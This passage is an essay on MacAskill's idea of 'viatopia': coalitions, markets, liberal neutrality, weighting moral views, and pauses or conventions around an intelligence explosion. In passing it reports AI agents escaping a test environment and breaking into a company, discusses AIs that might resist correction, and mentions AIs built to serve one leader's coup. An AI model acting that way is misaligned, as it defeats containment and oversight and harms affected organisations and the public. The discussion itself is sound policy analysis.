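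A coalition of democracies is an option in between. MacAskill would rather have such a coalition build superintelligence than have the United States do it alone, because any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition. If that chance were 20% for each of five countries, and independent, the chance of all five becoming authoritarian would be about 0.03%. The real risk would be higher, because the same technology would tempt all five governments. But the members would write the AI's rules together, and each would want a rule against helping anyone stage a coup in any of their countries. MacAskill is unsure whether such a coalition would be better than leaving development to regulated private companies.

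Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that an ordinary person would gain little by seizing as much power as possible. Someone confident in their own values might conclude that they should do this if the best future is a narrow target and other people won't converge on it. But suppose nobody converges, and the future is on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you had all the power. Making yourself a hundred times more powerful would raise the future's value to only a millionth. If many people would converge under good conditions, you can probably do more by helping to bring those conditions about. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this argument doesn't work for people who are already extremely powerful, who are also the most able to take over.

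### Leaving it to markets

Markets let people with different values trade without a single ruler. Simon, the forum commenter who proposed them as a route to viatopia, wanted governments to add competition rules and taxes on harms to third parties. In the exchange below Forethought's essay, Ord objected that an efficient market can still leave most people badly off unless somebody redistributes wealth. He accepted that trade from today's starting point might leave everyone at least as well off as they are now, but said billions of people could still be poor. Simon answered that existing taxes and transfers might grow with the economy, and that they were at least a better place to start than institutions designed from scratch.

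The starting distribution matters even more if people can buy galaxies. *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, a post about the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, objects to a future in which the distribution of wealth before AGI becomes permanent property rights over space. In that future, some people buy up other people's galaxies, and there is a permanent underclass, though its members are rich by 2026 standards.

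Goldstein and Salib share Simon's preference for existing institutions, and expect democracies to redistribute wealth peacefully and pay for public goods. They call viatopia and the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning that both sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. This criticism seems to apply more to the long reflection, which needs somebody to enforce a pause, than to MacAskill's idea of compromise, which relies on trade, shared power and taxes that people vote for.

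Public spending is essential to any version of the market proposal. In the example of the million galaxy owners, nobody cheats or has a monopoly, and everyone starts with an equal share. But if they can only buy and sell as individuals, each of them ends up with a thousandth of what they could have had. The theorem that competitive markets are efficient doesn't apply there, because it assumes there are no shared goods of this kind.

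Markets also respond only to what people with money want. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that people seeking their own wealth have made the whole world much richer. But self-interest gives people no reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, and it may lead them to create digital servants whose lives are bad. Simon's tax on harms to third parties would protect those servants only if the government already counted them as third parties.

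## Whether viatopia can be specified without taking a side on final values

Parts of MacAskill's proposal raise moral questions, which is awkward for an idea meant to help people who disagree about morality. For example, a government that taxes harms to third parties has to decide who counts as a third party. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill said that viatopia is compatible with many visions of a good society, and that if groups with different values can trade, "we don't need to pick a winner".

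The claim that viatopia can be specified without taking a side on final values could mean three things. The most ambitious is that viatopia assumes nothing about what is good for its own sake. A more modest reading is that people can justify viatopia without relying on any one moral view. A third is that viatopia serves every moral view equally well. A public library shows how these differ. A town can justify having one without deciding which books are best, but the library does more for readers than for people who prefer other pastimes, and the town has to assume that reading is worth paying for.

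MacAskill says that viatopia avoids committing to a narrow view of the good. That is compatible with committing to a broad one, and he doesn't claim that viatopia takes no side on final values. A footnote to the Forethought essay mentions "liberal neutrality", the ideal of a state with no view on the moral good, but he connects it with protopianism.

### Neutral reasons and neutral results

Political philosophers have long argued about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Alan Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) compares the two usual accounts. Under *neutrality of justification*, the state's fundamental reason for a policy can't involve a judgement about the value of a particular way of life. Under *neutrality of effects*, a policy can't make one way of life more successful than its rivals unless the state makes up for this elsewhere. Following Joseph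 Raz, Patten measures success by both how many people adopt a way of life and how easy it is to pursue.

Patten finds the first account too lenient. Suppose legislators have no idea which religion is true, but establish the majority's church because citizens will then respect the state more. Their reason is neutral, yet an official church is a textbook case of bias. He finds the second account too strict. If people are free to leave, unpopular ways of life lose members, so even basic liberties don't have neutral effects. Kymlicka had made the same point, and few liberals think the state owes those ways of life compensation.

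Patten prefers a third account, *neutrality of treatment*, under which the state helps or hinders rival ways of life equally and lets the results differ. In his example, a town opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want to play cricket, so the cricketers may never have enough players for a game, but the town has treated both groups alike.

A viatopia can't have neutral effects either. Open options, advanced technology and abundant resources help people who want to build things more than they help people who want to leave things alone. Equal treatment is also harder to achieve than in sport. A rule that lets anybody claim an empty star system treats all settlers alike, but someone who wants the stars left untouched gets nothing from it. Treating that person equally might mean closing some stars to settlement.

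The claim that viatopia assumes no final values is also false, but Patten shows why this may not defeat the idea. A country can stay neutral in a dispute between two others for its own reasons, such as preserving a friendship. Patten likewise thinks the state should be neutral because people deserve a fair opportunity to live by their own ideas of what is good. He acknowledges that this is a particular liberal value. It also limits how neutral the state should be. The state owes no neutrality to people who would deny others the same opportunity, and it may sometimes put other important values first.

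Viatopia seems to depend on values in the same way. Its supporters have to care how the whole future goes, think that people today could be badly wrong about morality, and want later generations to be able to correct any mistakes. The remaining claim, that people can justify viatopia without relying on any one moral view, is the most promising of the three, but turning the general idea into a plan requires several choices on which moral views disagree.

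### Choices that need a moral view

Someone has to decide who counts before a society can vote. Suppose 100 humans and 900 digital minds share a society and disagree about whether digital minds should have rights. If only the humans vote, the answer may well be no, and if everyone votes, it will probably be yes. Holding a vote to choose the voters raises the same problem. Future generations can't vote at all, so present people have to decide how much to consider them.

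"Shared power" also needs a definition. Dividing power equally among people, equally among countries or in proportion to wealth would produce very different societies. If every country had an equal share, a person in Iceland would have thousands of times as much power as a person in India. MacAskill argues that a single ruler would probably have the wrong moral outlook, but this won't persuade someone who is sure that a particular ruler has the right one.

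People also disagree about how much risk to accept. MacAskill's definition averages over possible futures, but his scale allows for some caution, because people score each future by comparing it with gambles between extinction and a best feasible future. A cautious person can therefore score a safe and pleasant future at 0.7, while a bolder person scores it at 0.1. A society certain to reach that future would be a viatopia for the first person but not for the second, even if they agreed about every fact.

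Risk aversion is different from giving suffering extra weight. Wiblin told MacAskill that he would never be indifferent to a gamble between an extremely good life and an extremely bad one. MacAskill answered that a person could count bads a thousand times as heavily as goods and still be risk-neutral. Someone filling in the scores has to decide how to treat both risk and suffering.

Whether a society counts as a viatopia may depend most on which futures are considered astronomically bad. Suppose a society will reach a future worth 0.95 unless something goes terribly wrong. It can have a 23% chance of a terrible future worth −1 and still meet the definition, but if that future is worth −100, the chance has to be below about 0.45%. Moral views also differ on which futures are this bad. A universe of blissful machines with no wild animals left might be close to ideal for a classical utilitarian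 and a catastrophe for someone who loves nature.

### Which kind of reflection to trust

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that people can't pick out an ideal process of reflection without relying on the values they already have. If so, a society can't avoid these choices by asking what people would think after reflecting well. MacAskill suggests a similar appeal to reflection in *Better Futures* for readers who don't believe in objective moral truth. They can read the "correct" moral view as the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection.

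Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Should her ideal process of reflection include reading it? Today she would call the effect brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would say it had opened her eyes. If there were an independent moral truth, she could ask which judgement was closer to it. On the theory Carlsmith is examining, there is no such truth, because the result of the ideal process determines what is valuable for her.

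Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the process. One is to find a standard that doesn't depend on her attitudes, such as full information. But no human brain could hold all the relevant information, so her fully informed self would be a very alien being. Carlsmith imagines that his own would have a brain the size of a galaxy and want to fill the world with intricate machines whose appeal it couldn't explain to him. He would have to decide whether it had discovered something precious or gone badly wrong. What it wanted might also depend on the order in which it had learned things.

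Another way is to use whatever process she prefers now. But she may be torn between several, and some people prefer a process that fixes their beliefs early and shuts out anything that might change them. The last way, using the process she would choose after ideal reflection, is circular. Carlsmith compares it to telling a group that the best voting procedure is whichever one the best voting procedure would select. This approach also rules out very little, since a brainwashed person may sincerely approve of the brainwashing.

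The same difficulty arises for a whole society. One community may think good reflection means studying evidence and hearing from critics, while another thinks it means prayer and listening to elders. People who follow either process could end up endorsing the one they used. Wei Dai objected that a viatopia that tries to make better arguments win has to decide what makes an argument better. Its AI advisers will spread whatever answer their designers choose.

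Carlsmith allows that different processes might agree, fully or in part. He doubts, for example, that many of his possible ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. So a society could run several kinds of reflection and rely most on conclusions that nearly all of them reach. This would help it avoid the worst options, but probably wouldn't settle the choice between the machines and the wild animals.

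### Three plans and three moral views

An invented example with three plans shows what follows when people can't agree on the values. *Expansion* means growing and settling space as fast as safety allows. *Shared power* means spreading control widely and letting groups trade. *Strict limits* means permanently banning space settlement and the creation of vast numbers of new minds. Each number is the share of the best feasible future, by the standards of one moral view, that a plan is expected to achieve.

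| Plan | Welfare-maximising view | Nature-preserving view | Suffering-averse view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.433 |
| Shared power | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Strict limits | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.533 |

Shared power is the only plan that reaches 0.5 on every view, so it is the only one that could count as a viatopia on all three. It also has the highest average. But it doesn't rank first on any view, and strict limits rank above it on two of the three. If each view had one vote, strict limits would win.

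Now suppose shared power scores 0.3 on the suffering-averse view, perhaps because people who hold that view expect others to extort money by threatening to create suffering. No plan then reaches 0.5 on every view. The average for shared power falls to 0.483, so strict limits has the highest average, at 0.533. If people instead choose the plan with the highest minimum score, they still choose shared power, whose minimum is 0.3, compared with 0.2 for expansion and 0.1 for strict limits. The choice of plan therefore depends on a factual question about extortion and on the rule people use to combine the scores.

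Whether shared power has the highest average also depends on the weights. If the nature-preserving and suffering-averse views have equal weight to each other, shared power comes first under the original scores only if the welfare-maximising view gets between about 31% and 55% of the total weight. With the lower score, that range shrinks to between 40% and about 44%.

The result of weighting views equally depends on how people count them. If the suffering-averse view is really two views, one Buddhist and one secular, and they give identical scores, then equal weights for all four views raise the average for strict limits to 0.6. Shared power gets only 0.54, even with its original scores. To avoid this, people could weight each view by how many followers it has, how much power those followers hold, or how likely the view is to be true. People who weight by followers treat the problem as one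 of fairness between people, while those who weight by likelihood are trying to find the right answer, which may not be the most popular view.

### What a common scale assumes

Averaging the scores assumes that 0.1 on one view is worth as much as 0.1 on another. A welfare-maximiser may object that strict limits would give up billions of galaxies, whereas the nature-preserver would lose the wildlife of one planet to expansion. The nature-preserver can reply that the number of galaxies matters so much only on the welfare-maximiser's view. Measuring each view against its own best future gives the views equal stakes, which is a moral decision about how to treat people who disagree.

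Setting the zero point of MacAskill's scale at extinction also causes problems. Suppose that someone with a suffering-averse view values extinction, in their own units, at 0, the best feasible future at 10 and the worst at −990. A future they value at −90 scores −9 on MacAskill's scale. If the scale ran from the worst future to the best instead, the same future would score 0.9. In an average with other views, a score of −9 would rule that future out, while 0.9 would count in its favour. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for any suffering can't use MacAskill's scale, because on that view even the best feasible future is no better than extinction.

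A low score can also mislead readers about what a future would be like. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against assuming that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value must be barren. It could be far better than today's world, with joy and freedom. The strict limits that a welfare-maximiser scores at 0.1 might produce a society that most people would love to live in.

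*Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism* gives reasons to doubt that there is a single scale even within one moral view. It draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on options that can't be ranked, which are already a problem for MacAskill's definition, and on Larry Temkin's argument that "better than" may not be transitive. One future could be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. If either Chang or Temkin is right, people may be unable to fill in the table even for their own view.

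### People who would refuse

Some people think the truth about how to live is already known, so for them keeping options open mostly means leaving society free to get it wrong. A religious believer who is certain that people who lose the faith lose their souls might think a century of open debate would do more harm than a plague. She also sees no option value in further reflection, because she doesn't expect to learn anything that should change her mind. MacAskill gives the example of a fundamentalist who thinks it would be abhorrent even to consider another position. Calling reflection neutral doesn't answer her objection to treating her faith as one hypothesis among many.

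A religious believer has reasons to want shared power, because a society that enforces one set of beliefs may not choose hers. In 1689 John Locke gave believers a religious reason for toleration, arguing that force can't produce the sincere belief that salvation requires. But he didn't extend toleration to atheists, because he thought they couldn't be trusted to keep promises. A believer who accepts Locke's argument might support peace and freedom of worship but not accept an AI that encourages her children to question everything.

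Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) also argues that preserving many values to avoid early lock-in is different from accepting that people will always disagree deeply about morality. On MacAskill's reasoning, a community's values are worth protecting partly because they might turn out to be right. That reason might no longer apply once reflection has gone far enough. The post also objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without its consent, and predicts that some of his views, such as those on human enhancement, will offend many people's consciences.

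Other people reject an open-ended technological future. Some of them want to protect particular things, such as Earth's forests or a community that does without machines. Shared power could serve them well, since people who want distant galaxies would gladly trade away their claims on Earth for them. But others think humans shouldn't spread through space at all, or shouldn't create new kinds of mind anywhere. No trade that sends settlers to other galaxies can satisfy them. On Patten's account, the state needn't be neutral towards this view if acting on it would deny others a fair opportunity to live as they choose. The objectors can answer that settlement is irreversible, so permitting it also takes an option away from everyone who comes later.

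People who put preventing suffering first have perhaps the strongest case against viatopia. They may not regard survival as good if it leads to a larger civilisation with more victims, and they have reason to fear keeping options open because some of those options involve terrible suffering. MacAskill puts improving good futures first partly because ways of reducing the risk of astronomical suffering are so hard to find that many who worry about it have concluded they are "clueless". That difficulty is a reason to work on something else for now, but it doesn't show that a society with many open options is safe. Someone who thinks extreme suffering matters most could reasonably prefer strict limits until people know how to prevent it.

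### If variety is good in itself

So far, the case for pluralism has mostly been that nobody knows which values are right, so it is safer to let several survive. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill that grew out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, offers a different reason, arguing that variety among lives or experiences makes a world better in itself.

MacAskill compares two worlds of the same size. In *Variety*, enormous numbers of people live excellent lives that differ in almost every way. In *Homogeneity*, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. He thinks Variety is better, but most theories of population ethics imply the opposite. Raising everybody in Variety to the level of its best-off person seems to make the world better, since everyone is at least as well off as before. The improved world has as many people at each level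 of welfare as Homogeneity. If only those numbers matter, the two are equally good, so Homogeneity is better than the original Variety. To avoid this conclusion, MacAskill limits both principles, that raising people's welfare makes a world better and that only the numbers at each level matter, to cases where variety stays the same.

He pictures the possible kinds of experience as a dark colour wheel, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own point and a small area around it. More experiences of the same kind make the area brighter, but each adds less than the one before, and brightness has an upper limit. The value of a world is the total brightness from its good experiences minus the total from its bad ones. In a simplified version with nine areas, endless copies of one kind of life are never worth more than 6, whereas a varied world can approach 9.

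On this view, even someone who is certain which kind of life is best has a reason to want other kinds too, so the case for pluralism doesn't depend on hedging against uncertainty. In MacAskill's simplified version, an area that receives *x* units of welfare has a brightness of *x*/(*x* + 1). If all resources go to the best kind of life and produce 6 units of welfare, the brightness is 0.86. Moving half the resources to a very different kind of life that is only half as good gives 3 units in one area and 1.5 in the other. The total brightness is then 0.75 + 0.6 = 1.35, so the mixture is better even though it contains less welfare (4.5 units rather than 6).

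The result changes when the amounts are small. With a hundredth of the resources, the best kind of life alone gives 0.057 and the mixture gives 0.044. MacAskill suggests that value should stay roughly proportional to welfare until there are enormous numbers of similar lives. So variety for its own sake would matter a great deal in choosing what to do with billions of galaxies, but very little in today's world or in an early viatopia. Societies still working out their values would have to justify pluralism mostly as protection against error.

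Variety of experience also isn't the same as variety of moral views, or as freedom. A single ruler who accepted the Saturation View could design a highly varied universe, while free people might all choose much the same life. MacAskill acknowledges the second possibility in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* and suggests that variety could be a moral public good. If people value variety, they might all prefer an arrangement in which different groups agree to live very differently. But some would then have to accept lives they consider second best, and their children might not have agreed to the arrangement.

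The view would also make a near-best future harder to reach. MacAskill says that a future full of joyful and highly diverse lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were human or descended from humans. The best futures might need AI minds and forms of life that seem alien to us. The Saturation View therefore requires much more than the variety on Earth that a nature-preserver might want.

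Suffering is the hardest problem for the view, as MacAskill acknowledges. If the badness of suffering levels off as the value of happiness does, one more barely good life can justify adding any amount of similar suffering to a world that already contains enough of it. If the badness of suffering grows without limit while the value of happiness doesn't, avoiding a tiny chance of an extremely bad future can outweigh a nearly certain utopia. A group that gives priority to preventing suffering would reject the first version, and most other people would find the second hard to accept.

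MacAskill thinks the Saturation View is the best alternative for people who reject simply adding up welfare, but he doesn't claim that it is true. Wiblin told him that he doesn't share the intuition about variety very strongly. MacAskill asks people who say this whether they would choose to repeat their single best moment forever. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to mapping and scoring experiences at all. It argues that people find out what is worth caring about by living, and that variety creates value through what they learn, so nobody could draw the map in advance.

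The Saturation View gives some people a new reason to support pluralism, but defining viatopia in a way that depends on that view would mean taking a side on final values.

### Broad overlap

The best defence of viatopia is that it doesn't need strict neutrality. In his later work, Rawls hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same institutions for their own reasons. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *A Political Liberal Interpretation of Liberal Neutrality* (2012) describes a similar kind of neutrality, in which a law can affect people very unequally and still count as neutral, as long as each person has a sufficient reason of their own to comply with it.

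For viatopia, this means a utilitarian might support shared power to get the distant galaxies, a believer to protect her church from rival faiths, and an environmentalist to keep the forests. They don't need a common scale of value, because each only has to use their own values to compare the plan with what would happen if they failed to agree.

Suppose that having no agreement has an expected value of 0.3 on the welfare-maximising and nature-preserving views and 0.2 on the suffering-averse view. Expansion is then worse than no agreement on the nature-preserving view, and strict limits is worse on the welfare-maximising view. Shared power is better than no agreement on all three views, even if its value on the suffering-averse view is only 0.3. It would no longer be a viatopia on that view, but people holding each of the three views would still have reason to agree to it. The agreement is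 fragile, because people who put suffering first might think that a divided humanity would never leave Earth. They might then expect 0.35 without an agreement and refuse to join.

Overlap also varies by feature. Nearly everybody has a reason to prevent nuclear war, and most groups have a reason to stop any rival from seizing permanent control. Far fewer want everyone to keep questioning their deepest beliefs. A society could therefore require all its members to keep the peace and accept limits on power, offer help with reflection to those who want it, and leave the rest to individual communities.

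Public spending would need similar care. Patten recalls Rawls's argument that, once the distribution of income is just, a government shouldn't make some citizens pay for optional benefits that only others want. Rawls thought people should pay for these benefits in proportion to what they get from them. Taxes for moral public goods fit this rule if taxpayers value those goods by their own standards. Taxes for a cosmic project don't fit it if half the taxpayers think the project is worthless, because that half would be paying for other people's ideal.

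Many different agreements could be better than none, and the groups would still have to bargain over which to choose. Those with the most to lose from failing to agree would be in the weakest bargaining position. Some people would also stay outside any overlap, such as those who want to convert everyone by force. A viatopia would have to stop them, and it could justify doing so only by appealing to values that they reject.

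## How a society might get there and what it would do differently

Groups that would gain from an agreement need time to negotiate it, and a race to build superintelligence may not leave them any. The promised account of viatopia in practice does not appear in Forethought's list of MacAskill's articles up to June 2026 or in the Forethought newsletter from mid-October to mid-November, but MacAskill and his colleagues have published several ideas about how to start.

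### One month at a time

Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* proposes a benign counterpart to lock-in escape velocity, in which short periods of reflection lead to longer ones. The leading country would stop frontier AI development for one month at the start of an intelligence explosion, a rapid speed-up in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Its leaders may then decide that they need another month, and after that several more. Nobody has to work out today how long the pause should be, because the people who decide later will know more about the danger and have better AI advisers.

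The first month of a pause requires a government that can stop its own companies and has a lead of more than a month. Each extension requires leaders who have learned how much they still don't know. A reader of the Forethought essay doubted the analogy between extending a pause and entrenching power. Rulers who entrench themselves want power throughout, but leaders' motives may change during a pause, so it's less clear why one pause should lead to a longer one. The first month might frighten leaders into caution, or it might pass quietly and make the danger look exaggerated.

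Suppose a pause starts at one month and leaders have an 80% chance of agreeing to each extension. If they add one month at a time, a year-long pause needs eleven extensions, and the chance of getting them all is about 9%. If each extension doubles the total length, four are enough to reach sixteen months, and the chance is 41%. Longer extensions make a pause more likely to last, but they commit people for longer before anyone knows whether the extra time is needed.

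If the leader in AI slows down, a rival who carries on will erode its lead. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, published in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in October 2026, Avi Parrack considers a measure milder than a pause, such as a cap on the computing power that labs use for research while they continue to deploy AI. He puts the US research lead at only a few months, but he thinks the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. One leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which he estimates would make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If that is right, a US lab that gave up a four-month lead and then returned to full speed could rebuild it in about four and a half months.

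Parrack adds that moving at full speed causes delays too, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A lead also helps little if China can steal the models, and a slower pace would give labs time to improve their security. His estimate assumes the computing advantage will last. His argument is also hard to reconcile with sharing power, because a country far enough ahead to slow down safely could ignore what other countries ask for.

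Leaders could also use a pause to entrench themselves. They would keep the strongest existing models while ordering domestic companies to stop, and they could cite the emergency to postpone elections. Requiring the legislature, the courts and allied governments to approve each extension would be one safeguard, but it would also make the pause more likely to end too soon. If each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, all three would agree only 73% of the time.

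### A constitution for one year

The essay applies the same method to lawmaking. Once someone has built human-level AI that reliably does what people intend, the leading country invites representatives of every country to a convention. They have a month to write a constitution for the world after AGI, covering matters such as who gets resources in space and what rights AIs have. If a month is too short, they can adopt a constitution that lasts a year and renegotiate it before it expires.

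This assumes that the hardest technical problem is solved, that countries can agree on who represents them, and that the host will obey rules it is strong enough to break. The reader who doubted the analogy also pointed out that a series of agreements lasting a month, then a year, then longer could itself be a gradual lock-in. If the constitution lapses when talks on a successor fail, every country has a reason to arm itself as the deadline approaches. If it stays in force until everyone accepts a successor, the countries it favours can keep it by refusing to agree. West Germany's founders meant the Basic Law to be provisional until reunification, but it is still Germany's constitution. That turned out well, but a temporary rule that let people keep whatever star systems they reached first could last just as long.

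The essay says deliberation might take thousands of years, or only months if people defer to AI advisers. Stefan Torges, in *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), also in the Forethought newsletter, thinks months would be enough for only part of this deliberation. AI can greatly speed up *learning*, the discovery of facts, but it can do much less for what Torges calls *becoming*, a change in what a person values. A man who wants revenge will still want it after an AI tells him that he would give up that desire if he became wiser. If Torges is right, a short convention could sensibly decide who may build dangerous machines, but it should leave open what people will eventually do with the galaxies.

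### A convention at the threshold

MacAskill gave a more detailed plan in Forethought's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026), though he doesn't currently intend to take the idea further. Governments would agree in advance on a threshold that marks the start of the explosion. A panel of experts would decide when AI had crossed it, using technical tests, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines.

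The United States would commit beforehand to pausing frontier development for one month at that point and holding a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they also verifiably paused and didn't steal AI models. The delegates would give their views, but MacAskill expects the United States to keep the final say, because he thinks a plan that gave other countries more power would be much less feasible. He compares this to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter the United States wrote almost entirely.

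Delegates would draft a set of treaties instead of a single constitution. These might limit further AI development, regulate new weapons, divide resources in space and the oceans, and settle the rights of digital minds. They would also have to protect democracy and people's incomes once nobody needs human soldiers or workers. MacAskill wants these negotiated together because they affect one another and a general convention could take up problems nobody has thought of yet.

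A threshold turns a gradual change into an event that politicians and the public can prepare for. The US would have a selfish reason to take part, because rivals with a place at the convention would be less tempted to steal models, cut off supplies or attack first. MacAskill also suggests that AI researchers could form a union and refuse to keep working past the threshold unless the government followed the plan.

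The pause would be difficult to time. It has to come before AI poses a serious risk of takeover and before any country is far more powerful than the rest, but late enough that AI can help with the negotiations and politicians can see what is coming. There may be no such moment, because a panel could find that AI had become dangerous before its advice was good enough to rely on. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

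MacAskill concedes that the plan won't help if the explosion takes only days or weeks, or if the leading country is less than a month ahead. Another objection is that the US might soon be powerful enough to ignore the treaties. He replies that it might keep them anyway, or that the treaties could assign further AI development to an international project. The second reply is better because it doesn't rely on goodwill. He also notes that specific agreements, such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, have worked much better than the League of Nations. That protocol had an advantage, though, because companies could make affordable substitutes for the chemicals it banned.

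A commenter on the forum copy asked what would happen if no explosion came. Governments might keep waiting for one and neglect the damage from gradual progress, or the panel might declare one too early. Some countries might also promise large concessions because they did not expect to have to keep them.

MacAskill considers early regulation of each issue the strongest alternative to a convention. He prefers a convention because its members would know more. He also expects planning one to encourage people to draft rules in advance. Those drafts would be useful even if the convention never met.

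### Work that can start earlier

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) lists things people could do before any convention. MacAskill warns that he hasn't examined them deeply and expects many to prove misguided or even harmful.

Several proposals are meant to prevent autocracy. Someone could build AIs loyal to one leader instead of an institution, perhaps in secret, or a small group could get sole access to AI that is good at strategy, hacking and weapons design. MacAskill suggests training AIs to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. He would also limit what even senior executives can do with their company's models, and have armies buy AI from several suppliers.

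He also wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, a multinational project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the US to join. Negotiations for a permanent agreement started after five years, and the agreement came into force four years later. For a society that includes digital minds, MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years, because a 20-year law would seem to last 20,000 years to a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human.

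He would delay large claims on resources in space, or adopt rules that take effect only when the space economy reaches, say, 1% of the size of Earth's. New laws could also require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims anything there. He thinks such a clause could pass with little opposition because few people expect it to matter soon.

A clause wouldn't stop a country that was prepared to use force. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (2026), Jordan Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that it would cost a country roughly $150–390 billion to try to shoot down its rivals' rockets as they launched. The US is already pursuing a missile defence system with similar abilities. They think an early lead in space would most likely be large but recoverable, and put the chance that it would let one country dominate everyone else at about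 5%.

MacAskill's last group of ideas is about AI that helps people think, such as fact-checkers, forecasters and advisers for politicians and diplomats. Governments may be slow to adopt these tools because of privacy and purchasing rules, and he guesses that society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much. The persuasion experiments give some reason to worry about relying on it too much, since people were bad at noticing when an AI told them falsehoods. He also suggests an independent agency that rates models on whether they leave users with more accurate beliefs, and the experiments make that idea more attractive.

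### Where the advice differs

Simon, the forum commenter who favoured markets, asked when a protopian and a viatopian would act differently. Popper and Kelly didn't write plans for superintelligence, so any comparison has to extend their methods to cover it.

| Choice | Utopian | Protopian | Viatopian |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast to develop AI | At whatever speed best serves the ideal | Quickly where it relieves urgent problems, slowly where it causes them | Slowly enough to make irreversible decisions well |
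| What values to give it | Those of the ideal society | Obedience and respect for the law, with faults fixed as they appear | Doubt about its own moral views, and a willingness to help people reflect |
| Who should control it | People committed to the ideal | Existing owners, with limits on abuses | Many groups, before any one of them can take over |

Protopians and viatopians could agree about how fast AI development should go now, because escaping AI agents are an urgent problem with identifiable victims. According to Parrack, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour. The two would disagree once engineers had fixed the fault. A protopian would probably let development resume, because sick people are waiting for cures. A viatopian would also ask whether a leader could use the repaired AI to stay in power forever, and might hold development back until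 there were safeguards against that. Some patients who could have lived would die because of the delay.

The ownership of distant star systems is an even clearer example for Simon. A protopian would give it low priority because vague law on the subject harms nobody today, while a viatopian would make it a high priority because the first claims may be permanent and cover nearly everything people will ever own. A utopian would care about it too, but would want to reserve the stars for one particular use.

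The advice on AI's values overlaps more than the table suggests. MacAskill thinks developers should aim for AIs that reason well about morality instead of AIs with a fixed moral view. An AI that reasons slightly wrongly may correct its own mistakes, whereas one with slightly mistaken values will probably try to preserve them. But an AI that wants to do whatever is best might resist people who tried to change it, and MacAskill admits that this could be a major trade-off. That risk gives anyone who wants mistakes to stay correctable a reason to start with AIs that accept correction. A protopian would be content to stop there if the AIs caused no trouble, but a viatopian would treat obedience as a temporary stage, because perfectly obedient AIs would also carry out their owners' moral errors.

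Protopians would normally treat concentrated power like a monopoly and act once someone abuses it. That may be too late if the abuser has an army of loyal machines. MacAskill would rather spread power beforehand, for instance by helping democratic allies of the US gain bargaining power by building data centres and making more of the world's advanced chips. This conflicts with his aim of making a pause possible, because a pause is easiest when one country is far ahead. He favours a single leader only if power is widely spread within that country, or if the leader is a coalition of democracies or a fully global project.

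Utopians can also favour dispersed control if their ideal society is decentralised. All three would try to prevent nuclear war and the theft of AI models. Viatopia's advice is distinctive mostly on harms that have no victims yet and that nobody will be able to undo.

### Whether delay should come first

Tristan Katz, in a comment on the Forethought essay, argued that a "positive vision" is the wrong way to frame something as dangerous as superintelligence. If superintelligence will change life as much as the evolution of humans did, but within a few years, Katz argued, the priority should be to delay it until people can make it safe. Katz compared MacAskill to someone who, just before the invention of nuclear weapons, described a good nuclear future without saying that the best course was to wait. Because readers might conclude that the transition to superintelligence was a good idea, Katz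 wanted any such vision to say explicitly that people should be trying to avoid it.

Jonas Hallgren replied that this depends on whether anyone can stop or slow the technology, and that if it is coming anyway, people need to think about how to use it well. Hallgren also thought people find it easier to work towards something specific than to follow an instruction not to act, because a clear picture of a good result helps them see which steps to take.

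The second point is true of many campaigns, but it doesn't really answer Katz, since someone could describe an equally attractive world that waited. The first point is stronger. Katz and MacAskill may disagree less than they appear to, though. Under MacAskill's definition, a few years' delay is a small loss compared with an irreversible mistake. He also lists slowing the intelligence explosion among his proposals, and both plans for a convention involve a pause or an attempt to buy time. He could meet most of Katz's concern by saying in the essay itself that he would prefer a slower transition. AI companies already use lists of future benefits to justify racing ahead, and they could use his essay the same way.

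### Finding support

MacAskill sees two main obstacles to slowing down. If the US slows, China could speed up and overtake it, and laws against improving software are hard to enforce. He is still somewhat hopeful, because leaders who are on top today have little reason to want an economy that doubles every six months. They also watch each other closely, so each could respond if the other cheated. He thinks the US could offer China a guaranteed share of the benefits, since 80% of a very large pie is better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. Most people would prefer the guaranteed share because they have little use for the last fifth, though someone who values resources linearly would be indifferent.

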